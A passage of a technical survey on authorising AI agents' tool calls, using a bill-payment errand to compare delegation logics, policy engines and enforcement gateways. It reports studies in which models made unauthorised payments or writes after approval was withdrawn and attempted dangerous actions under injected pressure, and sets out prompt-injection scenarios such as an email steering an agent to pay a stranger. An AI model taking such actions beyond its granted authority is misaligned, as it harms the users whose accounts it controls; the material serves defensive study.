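5. Pay Northwind $480. (This follows from 3 and 4.)

When the stranger makes a request, the bank can derive "the stranger says pay the stranger $4,800" but nothing further, because the list contains no premise like line 4 for the stranger.

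An agent adds a layer because it reports what somebody else wants. The server receives "the agent says the user says pay Northwind $480". Abadi and colleagues call this the agent quoting the user. Lampson and colleagues warn that a principal that quotes another could be mistaken or lying, and a deceived agent would send "the user says pay the stranger". The calculus therefore has a stronger form, "the agent for the user", which also requires evidence that the user delegated to the agent. An access-control list can name this combination and give it fewer rights than the user has alone.

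### The handoff rule

How does a server learn that one principal speaks for another? Lampson and colleagues use a handoff axiom, which lets a principal appoint others to speak for it. With ⇒ for "speaks for" and ⊃ for "implies", it reads:

(A says (B ⇒ A)) ⊃ (B ⇒ A)

They justify this axiom by arguing that B could have asked A to make each statement anyway. The handoff rule follows from the axiom and lets A's representative, A′, appoint B. If A′ speaks for A and says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A.

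The handoff rule is convenient for keys, which people replace often, but dangerous for agents. Suppose the user lets the agent speak for them, and an email containing a prompt injection leads the agent to sign "the stranger speaks for the user". The stranger can now speak for the user on every subject, not only payments.

Abadi and colleagues did not adopt the axiom in general because it would let any member of a group add new members. Lampson and colleagues kept it for simplicity, but conceded in a footnote that it is too powerful and that it would be better to assume only some instances of it. They also mention a qualified relation, under which A speaks for B only on certain statements, such as requests to read one file. An agent needs a relation like this because the user wants it to speak for them only about one bill.

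### Binder, Delegation Logic and SecPAL

Later languages can express limited delegation directly, and several build on Datalog. A Datalog fact such as `owner(user, acct417)` states that a relation holds. A rule has the form `head :- body`, which means the head holds if everything in the body holds. Words that start with a capital letter are variables.

*Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language* (DeTreville, 2002) adds "says" to Datalog. In Binder, each service has its own facts, rules and key pair. When a service imports a signed statement, Binder labels it with the signer's key, so an invoice record from the billing service becomes `billing says invoice(...)`. Because of this label, the statement has no effect until a local rule refers to it. A service can rely on the billing service for invoices through a rule that accepts its invoice statements, and that rule gives the billing service no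 influence over who owns an account.

Binder has no built-in "speaks for" because rules can express the same relationship. Certificates can carry rules as well as facts, and Binder labels both imported facts and the conclusions of imported rules with the signer's key. A rule from the billing service can therefore produce only statements of the form "billing says ...". Biscuit's limits on which facts a check can use serve a similar purpose.

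Delegation Logic instead builds delegation into the language. Li and colleagues compile it into ordinary logic programs, so it can run on existing engines such as Prolog.

*Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2007) presents SecPAL, a language that reads almost like English. A server can delegate to a billing service by stating "Server says Billing can say x is an invoice". SecPAL has only three deduction rules, which cover conditional statements, delegation through "can say", and one principal acting as another. A subscript on "can say" controls re-delegation. With 0, the billing service must make the statement itself, and with ∞, it may pass the right on, perhaps to an outside bookkeeper. Becker and colleagues criticise earlier languages, including Delegation Logic, because principals could get round the languages' limits on re-delegation.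 They prove that in SecPAL a derivation through the 0 form depends only on statements from the named delegate.

### Deriving the Northwind payment

The example below uses Binder's notation, plus a numerical comparison of the kind SecPAL allows. The names `user` and `billing` stand for the public keys of the user and the billing service. When the user approves the errand, their application signs F2 and F3. The billing service signs F4, and the payment server supplies F1 and F5 from its own records and the incoming call.

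```
F1  owner(user, acct417).
F2  user says may_pay(agent, acct417, northwind).
F3  user says limit(agent, acct417, 500).
F4  billing says invoice(inv31, user, northwind, 480).
F5  request(agent, acct417, northwind, 480, inv31).
```

The server's policy consists of five rules:

```
R1  delegate(G, Acct, Payee) :-
      owner(P, Acct), P says may_pay(G, Acct, Payee).
R2  limit(G, Acct, Max) :-
      owner(P, Acct), P says limit(G, Acct, Max).
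R3  owed(Acct, Payee, Amt, Inv) :-
      owner(P, Acct), billing says invoice(Inv, P, Payee, Amt).
R4  within_limit(G, Acct, Amt) :-
      request(G, Acct, Payee, Amt, Inv),
      limit(G, Acct, Max), Amt <= Max.
R5  allow(G, Acct, Payee, Amt, Inv) :-
      request(G, Acct, Payee, Amt, Inv),
      delegate(G, Acct, Payee),
      owed(Acct, Payee, Amt, Inv),
      within_limit(G, Acct, Amt).
```

R1 and R2 accept an account owner's word on who may pay from the account and how much. R3 accepts the billing service's word on what the owner owes. The permission then follows in five lines:

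1. `delegate(agent, acct417, northwind)`, by R1 from F1 and F2.
2. `limit(agent, acct417, 500)`, by R2 from F1 and F3.
3. `owed(acct417, northwind, 480, inv31)`, by R3 from F1 and F4.
4. `within_limit(agent, acct417, 480)`, by R4 from F5 and line 2, since 480 is at most 500.
5. `allow(agent, acct417, northwind, 480, inv31)`, by R5 from F5 and lines 1, 3 and 4.

Without F4, the invoice record, lines 1, 2 and 4 still follow, because the user has appointed the agent and $480 is within the limit. Line 3 does not follow, because R3 requires a statement from the billing service. One of R5's conditions is therefore not met, and the server rejects the payment.

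A deceived agent might try to supply the missing invoice record by signing one itself. The server would import this as `agent says invoice(...)`, which no rule uses. The stranger's request for $4,800 fails more conditions: the user never named the stranger as a payee, the billing service has no such invoice, and the amount is over the limit.

These rules are positive, meaning that every condition requires something to be present. Reasoning with them is monotone, so adding premises never removes a conclusion. If the user later signs a new limit of $300, both limits hold. R4 needs only one limit that covers the amount, so the server still pays $480. To make the lower limit effective, the server would have to delete the old statement or let it expire.

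As with tokens, the server needs its own record of past payments to avoid paying invoice 31 twice. DeTreville acknowledges that Binder cannot express changing state, such as how many times a customer may still play a film.

### Why the server always reaches an answer

In a more powerful logic, a search that has found no proof may just need to run longer. A payment server can't wait indefinitely, so it needs a language in which it can establish that no proof exists.

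Datalog provides this because its rules can't create new values. The server can start from the facts, apply every rule in every possible way, add the new conclusions, and repeat until a round adds nothing. For the Northwind payment, the first round produces lines 1 to 3, the second produces line 4, and the third produces line 5. The fourth adds nothing, so the server stops. The five facts contain eight names and numbers, and `allow` takes five arguments, so there are at most 8⁵, or 32,768, possible `allow` facts. The number of possible facts is finite and every round before the last adds at least one, so the process must end.

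Binder inherits this guarantee. DeTreville translates "C says" into an extra argument of each fact, which turns a Binder program into plain Datalog.

Arithmetic could prevent evaluation from terminating, because a rule that derived a limit of Max + 1 from every limit of Max would produce new limits forever. SecPAL avoids this by requiring that other parts of a statement supply every value before a comparison tests it. Becker and colleagues prove that evaluation terminates under these conditions.

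They also prove that SecPAL has polynomial data complexity, which means that if the rules stay fixed, the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of facts. R4, for instance, has six variables. With n names and numbers there are n⁶ ways to fill them in, so doubling n multiplies the possibilities by 64. Real engines look up matching facts and try far fewer combinations.

The power depends on the rules, however, and a rule with 30 variables could be very slow to evaluate. A server that accepts rules from agents, as Binder's certificates allow, should limit the size of those rules. With that precaution, Datalog is fast enough to run before each tool call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives Datalog's guaranteed termination and polynomial evaluation time as reasons for using it to check agents' actions.

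### Letting the agent find the proof

The server can leave the search for a derivation to the requester. In *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (1999), Andrew Appel and Edward Felten had the requester build the proof and the server check it, an approach also known as proof-carrying authorisation. According to DeTreville, their logic is more powerful than Binder but has no procedure that can decide every request. The server doesn't need one, because checking a finished proof is much easier than finding it.

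For the Northwind payment, the agent would send the signed statements F2 to F4 together with lines 1 to 5. The server would check the signatures, add its own F1 and F5, and confirm that each line follows by the rule given for it.

This division of work suits an untrusted agent because a proof's validity does not depend on who found it. The agent can look for one with a search program, a language model or guesswork. If the model invents an invoice, the signature check fails, and if it leaves out the limit, line 5 no longer follows. Lampson and colleagues point out that gathering evidence may take many databases and distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can check the result. Only that algorithm, the encryption and the keys need to be correct, because a fault elsewhere can cause a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful payment.

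The agent might also withhold evidence. This gains it nothing if the rules are all positive, because removing premises never adds a conclusion. But if a rule depends on the absence of a statement, such as "pay unless the user has cancelled", the agent could get a payment approved by hiding the cancellation.

One drawback is that the agent needs to know the server's policy to build a proof, and some services may not want to disclose theirs. DeTreville also thought it impractical to put hand-written proof-building code at every site that makes requests. A language model might now do part of that job, and its mistakes would lead to refused requests.

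A more serious limit is that an agent can choose among valid proofs. If the user has authorised payments from two accounts, proofs exist for both, and DeTreville observes that the requester may be the only one who knows which is preferable. Leaving the choice to the requester is reasonable when the client is honest, but a manipulated agent could pick the account with the overdraft fee, and its proof would still be valid.

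### Cedar, Open Policy Agent and OpenFGA

Companies that deploy agents mostly use general policy engines rather than research languages. None of the three engines below has an operator like "says", so other software usually has to verify who made each statement before passing it to the engine as a fact.

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, whose AgentCore platform uses it to check agents' tool calls. Policies permit or forbid actions:

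```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payer",
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource == Account::"417"
) when { context.payee == "Northwind" && context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (
  principal, action == Action::"send_payment", resource
) when { context.payeeIsNew };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. The second policy above blocks payments to newly added payees, even if another policy permits them. A company can use such a policy to set a limit that individual teams can't loosen by adding permit policies.

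Cedar has no loops or recursion. A policy can test whether a principal belongs to a group, directly or through other groups, but it can't define a new relation that follows a delegation chain of any length. In return, Cedar supports automated analysis. Joseph Cutler and colleagues designed the language so that a tool can translate policies exactly into logical formulas (*Cedar*, 2024). A solver can then compare two versions of a policy over all possible requests. If somebody changes `<= 500` to `<= 5000`, the solver can produce a request that only the new version allows, such as a payment of $501. Ordinary testing would find this change only if somebody tried an amount in that range.

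Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose engine whose language, Rego, extends ideas from Datalog to nested data such as JSON. The payment rule might read:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "send_payment"
    input.args.payee == "Northwind"
    input.args.amount <= 500
}
```

All the lines inside the braces must hold. Several `allow` rules act as alternatives, and the default applies if none succeeds. Rego can also return structured answers, such as a list of reasons for a refusal. It prohibits recursive rules, but has a built-in function for finding everything reachable in a graph. Other built-in functions process text, verify signed tokens and make network requests. These features make Rego convenient for policies that draw on many kinds of data, but much harder than Cedar to analyse exhaustively.

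Relationship-based access control treats permission as a path in a graph. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) builds on OpenFGA, an open-source engine modelled on Zanzibar, Google's authorisation system. The engine stores relations such as "the accountant is a member of bookkeepers", "bookkeepers can view the receipts folder" and "the March receipt is in the receipts folder". To decide whether the accountant can view the March receipt, it looks for a path through these relations. This amounts to applying a recursive Datalog rule that anyone who can view a folder can view what it contains.

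| | Cedar | Open Policy Agent | OpenFGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a policy | Permit and forbid policies | Rego rules over structured data | Relations and rules for combining them |
| Long chains | Stored hierarchies only | Built-in graph function | Followed directly |
| The $500 limit | A condition in the policy | A condition in the rule | A condition attached to a relation |

Cedar or Rego would suit the Northwind payment better, because the decision depends mainly on the arguments of one call. OpenFGA fits shared documents and agents that delegate to other agents.

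*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) shows why a graph engine has to store the grants themselves, and not only who currently has access. Suppose a user grants access to an agent, which grants it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent now has access, whether or not the user has also granted it access directly. If the user then revokes the grant to the agent, the sub-agent should keep access only if it has that direct grant. For a single right and five agents, the paper's lower bound gives 1,024 histories that agree on who can reach whom through delegation but need different decisions after some future sequence of changes.

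The same work gives a reason to keep this bookkeeping out of the language model. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models short extracts of a delegation history, in pairs of cases that called for opposite answers. Each model got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. The extracts omitted information, so the experiment didn't test reasoning over a full history, but an agent that relies on a summary of past grants would face the same problem.

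### Delegation and scope in "Overlaying Governance"

Many organisations already have working rules about which employees can see which files. Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, propose adding agents to these rules without rewriting them. Their method adds agents, sessions and scopes to the graph as new types. A session is one running instance of an agent. A scope is a context, such as a project. Resources belong to scopes, and sessions can be active in them.

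An agent may view a document if both of these conditions hold:

- A chain of delegations leads to the agent from a human who may view the document.
- The agent has an active session in the document's scope, or in a broader scope that contains it.

Delegations can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a required network. Ibrahim and Li also describe delegations that limit how often agents may pass them on or that need several people's approval, though both kinds require additions to the core model. Because the engine evaluates the current graph at each check, deleting a delegation cuts off every agent whose access depended on it and leaves no copies of a token in circulation.

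They prove that the addition leaves human permissions unchanged, and that an agent obtains a permission only if the graph shows that some human holds it, a valid delegation chain connects that human to the agent, and the agent is in a suitable scope.

The theorem doesn't require the human to have delegated that particular permission. Ibrahim and Li describe an agent that reads design documents for a developer, Alice. One document contains an instruction to push code, but the agent can't comply because Alice's side delegated only reading to it. In the core model, however, a delegation from Alice covers everything she may do within the scope. The restriction to reading has to come from an extra condition or a separate scope, and Ibrahim and Li leave a general treatment of narrowing to future work. In the Northwind errand, an agent that could pay anyone the user could pay would still satisfy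 the theorem.

Ibrahim and Li measured speed and memory use on synthetic data that imitates Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long with agents in the graph as without them, which suggests that a minority of checks were much slower. The checks therefore seem fast enough to run before tool calls. Ibrahim and Li did not attack a working agent, so their claim that the method contains the effects of prompt injection depends on the model and its assumptions.

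### A valid proof for a bill nobody owes

A derivation shows that an action follows from the policy and the facts, but not that the facts are true or that the policy expresses what the user wanted. Palumbo and colleagues state that their own guarantee likewise assumes that the recorded facts are faithful and that the policy matches the user's intentions.

Suppose the stranger sends a forged Northwind invoice for $499, and the billing service records it. The service signs `invoice(inv32, user, northwind, 499)`, all five lines follow as before, and the server pays Northwind $499 that the user doesn't owe. The policy is also flawed if the user meant $500 as a total limit, because R4 checks each payment separately. Ten forged invoices for $499 would each pass, costing $4,990 in total.

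The derivation does make such errors easier to trace. It lists every premise behind the payment and who signed each one, so the user can see that the $499 depends on F4's replacement, which the billing service signed. The fix is then to make R3 require better evidence, such as an invoice signed with Northwind's own key.

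## Checking each tool call before it takes effect

A rule that limits payments to $500 protects an account only if some component checks every payment call against it and can block the calls that break it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation. Yet several widely used libraries for building agents check only that the model has named an available tool, then run it with whatever arguments the model wrote.

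### Offering a tool and authorising a call

The developer of the Northwind agent chooses which tools the model can see. Leaving out send_payment stops the agent from paying anyone, but including it lets the agent pay $4,800 to the stranger as easily as $480 to Northwind. Tools usually also have a schema that gives the type of each argument, such as text for the payee and a number for the amount, but the call to pay the stranger fits the schema too.

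For each tool call, an enforcement point has to decide whether the agent may make that call, with those arguments, for that user. According to Surapani and colleagues, the permission systems of the large cloud providers come closest to making this decision among deployed products. Amazon's, for example, can restrict an agent to certain groups of actions, but the agent's credential doesn't show which task a call belongs to.

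### An audit of three frameworks

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examined whether agent frameworks authorise each call before running it. The audit covered LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the public source code and traced the path from the model's output to the tool, looking for a check that would stop the call if the argument values failed it.

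| Software | Version | Default checks before a tool runs |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | commit 00ad96c | Tool name, usually argument types |
| LangGraph | commit bdb323e | Tool name, usually argument types |
| LlamaIndex | 0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | Tool name |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | List of permitted actions, scope of the Stripe key |

None of them had such a check by default. LangChain lets developers attach callbacks to tool calls, but these observe the calls and are not a mandatory veto. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but does not treat it as a security event. Stripe's toolkit forwards the model's choice of amount, currency and customer if the action is on the list and the key covers it.

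Mellafe Zuvic then gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The payment service was simulated, but LangChain's own code ran the call. LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test.

The finding concerns the frameworks' default behaviour, which developers can change. In LangChain they can add a step that asks a person to approve calls, and the author of a LlamaIndex tool can build such a step into the tool. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks. Mellafe Zuvic does not present the results as vulnerabilities in the frameworks.

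Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Delegation Without Trust* about a partly different group of frameworks. They ran LangGraph 1.2.10 with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. All three left authorisation to the developer. MCP's July 2026 rules gave only partial protection, against stolen tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, but they note that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system.

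The missing check matters more for some models than for others. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. The tools were harmless imitations, so these figures count only attempts. They suggest that developers who choose a cheap model for high-volume work most need an external check.

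### ScopeGate and an amount that was not a number

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program that sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if:

1. The operator's policy lists the tool.
2. Every restricted argument has a value on the operator's list for that argument.
3. Any payment or refund amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. The surrounding program has supplied an idempotency key where the policy requires one. This is a unique value that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request.

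If a check fails or the program hits an error, ScopeGate refuses the call. The stranger's payment would fail at step 2, as long as the model had no influence over the list. If the model could add payees, the email that led it to make the bad call could also lead it to add the stranger to the list.

ScopeGate stopped all 48 attacks in a fixed set, which included lookalike characters, wrong data types and misspelled tool names. In a 40-round test, a language model (GLM-5.2) received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 legitimate ones, and ScopeGate allowed only the legitimate ones. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 calls in a separate test of normal use.

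The fixed set exposed a mistake in an earlier prototype. Floating-point arithmetic includes a special value called NaN, "not a number", which can result from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any comparison of size with NaN is false. A check that refuses amounts above the ceiling therefore lets NaN through:

```python
# NaN > 500 is false, so this does not refuse NaN
if amount > 500:
    refuse()

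# NaN is not finite, so this does
if not (isfinite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= 500):
    refuse()
```

The corrected version describes the amounts to accept and refuses everything else.

These tests are small, and the same person wrote the gate and the 48 attacks. A fixed policy also doesn't change with the user's current request, so the agent could pay any listed payee up to the ceiling during any task.

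### AgentCap: a token for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine checks on each call with capability tokens. Whenever the model proposes a call, a wrapper around the MCP tools asks a policy engine for a token. The engine issues one only if seven conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in the sandbox, where AgentCap confines agents after repeated suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested permission is in the policy's catalogue.
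3. No protected argument comes solely from untrusted text.
4. The policy allows this tool for the purpose that the model has declared.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens from the same session for any prerequisites.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent holds.

The example policy for a bank protects the recipient of a payment and first requires a token for reading the balance. The payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once.

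In the Northwind errand, the agent would read the balance, propose the payment and declare the purpose "pay_bill". Northwind's name appears in the user's request, which the policy treats as trusted, so condition 3 holds. The stranger's account appears only in an email, so the engine does not issue a token for it. The declared purpose makes little difference, because a deceived model would declare "pay_bill" too. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that a declared purpose does not prove good intent.

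The example policy still doesn't enforce the $500 limit. It doesn't protect the amount, and the policy language has no field for a numerical limit on an argument, so an inflated payment of $4,800 to Northwind could get a token. If the policy did protect the amount, the engine would refuse the correct payment of $480, because that figure appears only in the invoice, unless the policy trusted that part of the invoice.

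The trust score could also block legitimate payments. By default an agent starts at 0.8, and each refused call or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7. Three in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274, which puts the agent in the sandbox. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Since the example policy requires 0.8 for payments, a single refusal would block payments until the agent had recorded 79 normal outcomes. A stranger who provoked one refused call could therefore stop the agent from paying Northwind.

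Once the engine issues a token, the wrapper sends it with the call to a gateway. The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry, revocation status and number of calls left, and confirms that the right agent is presenting it for the right action and resource. The token does not list the call's arguments, so the design depends on the wrapper to send the same arguments that the engine approved.

An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows delegation between agents of those types. With a prime marking the delegated token, the rule is:

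```
action'   = action
resource' = resource
budget'   ≤ budget     (number of calls)
expiry'   ≤ expiry
depth'    < depth      (further delegations allowed)
```

This attenuation is coarser than in the AAT draft, where an agent could pass on permission to pay exactly $480. But comparing two AgentCap tokens is much easier, because it takes only two equality tests and three size comparisons. The gateway checks the rule, the signature and the revocation status at every step of the chain.

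Conditions 6 and 7 can conflict. A policy might require an agent to hold token A before it can obtain token B, but also forbid it from holding both at once, which makes B impossible to obtain. AgentCap includes an analyser that looks for such conflicts before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that a conflict of this kind prevented any agent from obtaining `delete_customer`. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected a similar conflict in their banking policy. These mistakes don't let attackers in, but an administrator could be tempted to disable the rules when a legitimate task keeps failing.

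### AgentCap's benchmark results

AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used its 97 benign tasks and 949 attacked instances, in which a tool returns text containing an injected instruction. They also used InjecAgent's 1,054 attacked instances and built 51 clean ones from its 17 user tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

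| Benchmark and model | Attack success rate, without and with AgentCap | Loss of clean utility | Utility under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 3.1 points | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 7.2 points | 75.68%, 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 11.7 points | 74.10%, 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 5.9 points | 72.96%, 65.37% |

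Clean utility, the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it, fell in every setting because AgentCap also refused some legitimate calls, such as those whose protected argument had no trusted source. The checks added little delay, since a language model usually takes seconds to write a call. Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds, verifying one took 79.9, and checking a chain of three delegations took 151.4.

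Some attacks that still worked on GPT-4o produced a misleading written answer, so the gateway had no tool call to stop. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, or arrived through a field that the policy hadn't labelled as untrusted. Better policies could block the last two kinds, but someone has to think of every such argument and field in advance.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, which checks calls against rules that a language model writes for each task. On the same 949 instances with GPT-4o, Progent let through more attacks than AgentCap and completed fewer tasks. It completed 68.04% of tasks without attacks and 59.64% under attack, compared with AgentCap's 78.35% and 74.88%. Progent's rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated. *Progent* (2025) reports better results on AgentDojo, where the system cut attack success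 from 39.9% to 1.0% and utility held steady. The two test set-ups differed, with attack success starting at 39.9% in *Progent* and 45.63% in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests.

The comparison also sets rules people wrote beforehand against rules a model wrote on the spot. In a matched test in *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attack succeeded against either Progent with hand-written rules or the rival system. AgentCap's lead may therefore come more from its hand-written policies than from its tokens.

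Those policies are the main weakness of the evidence. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote them before the test runs and did not tailor them to particular attacks, but they worked from the benchmark's tool and task descriptions. For InjecAgent, they also used its list of the correct tool for each task. A real administrator doesn't know future requests, and would have to allow more calls or refuse more legitimate ones. Each condition ran only once, and both models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which other studies already use. AgentCap's results are good evidence that a well-fitted policy can stop standard attacks, but we can't infer much from them about how often real policies will fit.

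### Cancelling a permission

Suppose the user cancels the Northwind payment while the agent is working. The token is still genuine, so the payment server needs a way to detect the cancellation.

| Method | What the server does | How long a cancelled token can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Compares the token with a clock | Until it expires |
| Revocation list | Downloads a list of cancelled tokens at intervals | Until the next download |
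| Online check | Asks the issuer about the token at each call | From the issuer's answer until the payment |

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the risk but require more renewals. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests lifetimes of about five minutes, which would suit a payment, but an hour's work would need at least 12 tokens. An online check takes effect faster, but whenever the server can't reach the issuer, it has to refuse payments or risk accepting a token that is no longer valid. The same paper describes a compromise in which the issuer publishes a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents a whole set of tokens. Each token carries a small proof that the server can check against the latest value.

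Delegation makes revocation harder because when the user revokes the agent's token, a sub-agent may still hold one derived from it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) treats the sub-agent's continued activity as a security failure in itself, and requires that revoking a grant also invalidate any grants derived from it. A server can enforce this by checking every token in the chain, but if it has to query a different issuer for each one, the delay grows with the length of the chain.

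Even the online check can miss a cancellation. The issuer may confirm that the token is valid, and the user may then cancel before the payment goes through. Checking more often makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

### Checking in the same step as the effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes closing this gap with commit-time authorisation, in which the service that makes a change permanent checks the permission as part of the same indivisible operation. For example, a bank's database could confirm the user's approval and record the payment in one transaction, so that no cancellation could happen between the two steps.

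The proposal also specifies what the service should check. For the Northwind payment, it would need evidence that:

- The user's approval still stands.
- The facts behind the approval, such as Northwind's saved account number, have not changed.
- Earlier steps, such as a confirmation on the user's phone, are complete.
- The request matches the approved payment exactly.
- Nobody has cancelled the task that the payment belongs to.

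All of this evidence must belong to the same approval, which is a stronger requirement than finding an approval for each condition separately. Suppose the user approves the payment when version 7 of Northwind's account details is on file. The details change to version 8, and the user approves the payment again, then withdraws the second approval but not the first. A server that checked each condition separately would find an approval that hasn't been withdrawn (the first) and a record that matches the current account details (from the second). It would then pay the new account, even though the only remaining approval was for the old one.

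In the simplest case, one service holds both the approvals and the account. If they are in different services, the approval service issues a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact payment, and the bank uses it up in the transaction that records the payment. This reopens the gap a little, because the user can't cancel a reservation once it is issued. The gap lasts at most as long as the reservation's lifetime plus any difference between the two services' clocks.

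Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for related faults, since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, whose agents run commands or edit files. In 12 cases, the approval never covered what the product did. One product, for instance, showed the user a command but left out some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, if somebody rewrote a script after the user approved `sh ./script.sh`, the agent would run the new contents. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so we can't infer from them how common such faults are across products.

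### Agents that miss a cancellation

Santos-Grueiro tested whether the agent could notice the change on its own, using 18 tasks in which the resource's owner withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. The agent was instructed to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. In some runs it received no signal, in others a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often it completed the task by making an unauthorised change when the service itself did not check.

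| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter refused many of the requests. The "no signal" column is also a little unfair to the models, since their tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. The status tool results are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs and nearly always stopped, while Sonnet used it in 12 and mostly carried on. Notices worked very well for the three strongest models, but they can't help if the cancellation comes after the model has sent its last request.

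Common approval features have the same weakness. LangChain's feature asks a person to approve a call and later runs it without checking whether the approval still holds. In tests where the approval lapsed before the call ran, LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorised writes, while Santos-Grueiro's additional check refused all 28 in matching runs.

The authorisation check needs to be part of the write, not a separate step just before it. In one group of tests, Santos-Grueiro sent three services 12 unauthorised requests. Checking the resource just before writing stopped only three of them, while checking the full evidence during the write stopped all 12. Both approaches allowed all 12 legitimate requests.

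Agents can sometimes recover from a refusal. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs in a program and then tried to publish the result. When permission to publish to the live system disappeared without warning, a service that ignored approvals accepted all 12 publications, while a service with the full check accepted none of 12. In 11 of the 12 runs with the full check, the agent then followed a suggestion in its instructions and published to a test system, for which it had separate permission.

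Ordinary task scores can hide unauthorised actions. Santos-Grueiro ran three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that scores agents on the final state of a database, and revoked the customer's permission just before the agent was due to change the database. Four of the five models made the change every time and received full marks.

The checks added little time in these tests. Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. But because the checks are strict, they refuse requests when many agents work on one record. With 16 simultaneous requests, only one could succeed, because the first change invalidated the version of the record on which the other 15 approvals depended. Very short reservations were also a problem, because when 16 workers shared one client program, almost none could use a reservation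 within 100 milliseconds. Most of these experiments used small, artificial tasks with policies that Santos-Grueiro wrote, so they show how the mechanism behaves but not how often real agents need it.

### Keeping the record outside the model

A check at the moment of payment still depends on an accurate record of who granted what. In their ResidualAuth work, Choi and colleagues showed why a list of current permissions is not enough to process a revocation. They also calculated how much a system must store. For one permission and 100 agents that can all delegate to one another, it needs about 100 bits without revocation and up to about 10,000 bits with it, which is only a little over a kilobyte.

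Storing the record therefore takes little space, but language models are poor at keeping it. Choi and colleagues had two open-weight models update a short written memory as grants, revocations and expiries arrived. The models then had to decide pairs of cases that called for opposite answers. Using its own memory, Qwen got both answers right in 57 of 96 pairs, and Gemma did so in 61. With an exact record that fitted in the same space, Qwen got 94 pairs right and Gemma 88.

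Choi and colleagues also compared a system that carried out whatever Qwen proposed with one that first checked each proposal against a trusted record. Qwen made eight unauthorised attempts in 128 trials with each system. The first system carried out all eight and the second blocked all eight. Qwen's own judgement was no better with the check in place, as it never got both answers right in a pair. A check with a perfect record would be expected to block all eight attempts, and Choi and colleagues did not test one with an outdated record.

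### Actions that the enforcement point cannot govern

All these systems assume that every call passes through the enforcement point. If the agent's program also holds the bank's access key, or can reach the bank over another network connection, an injected instruction could lead it to bypass the checks. Santos-Grueiro's formal proofs include a counterexample in which a write that avoids the protected service takes effect without authority. The operator therefore has to keep the real credentials at the enforcement point and block every other route to the service.

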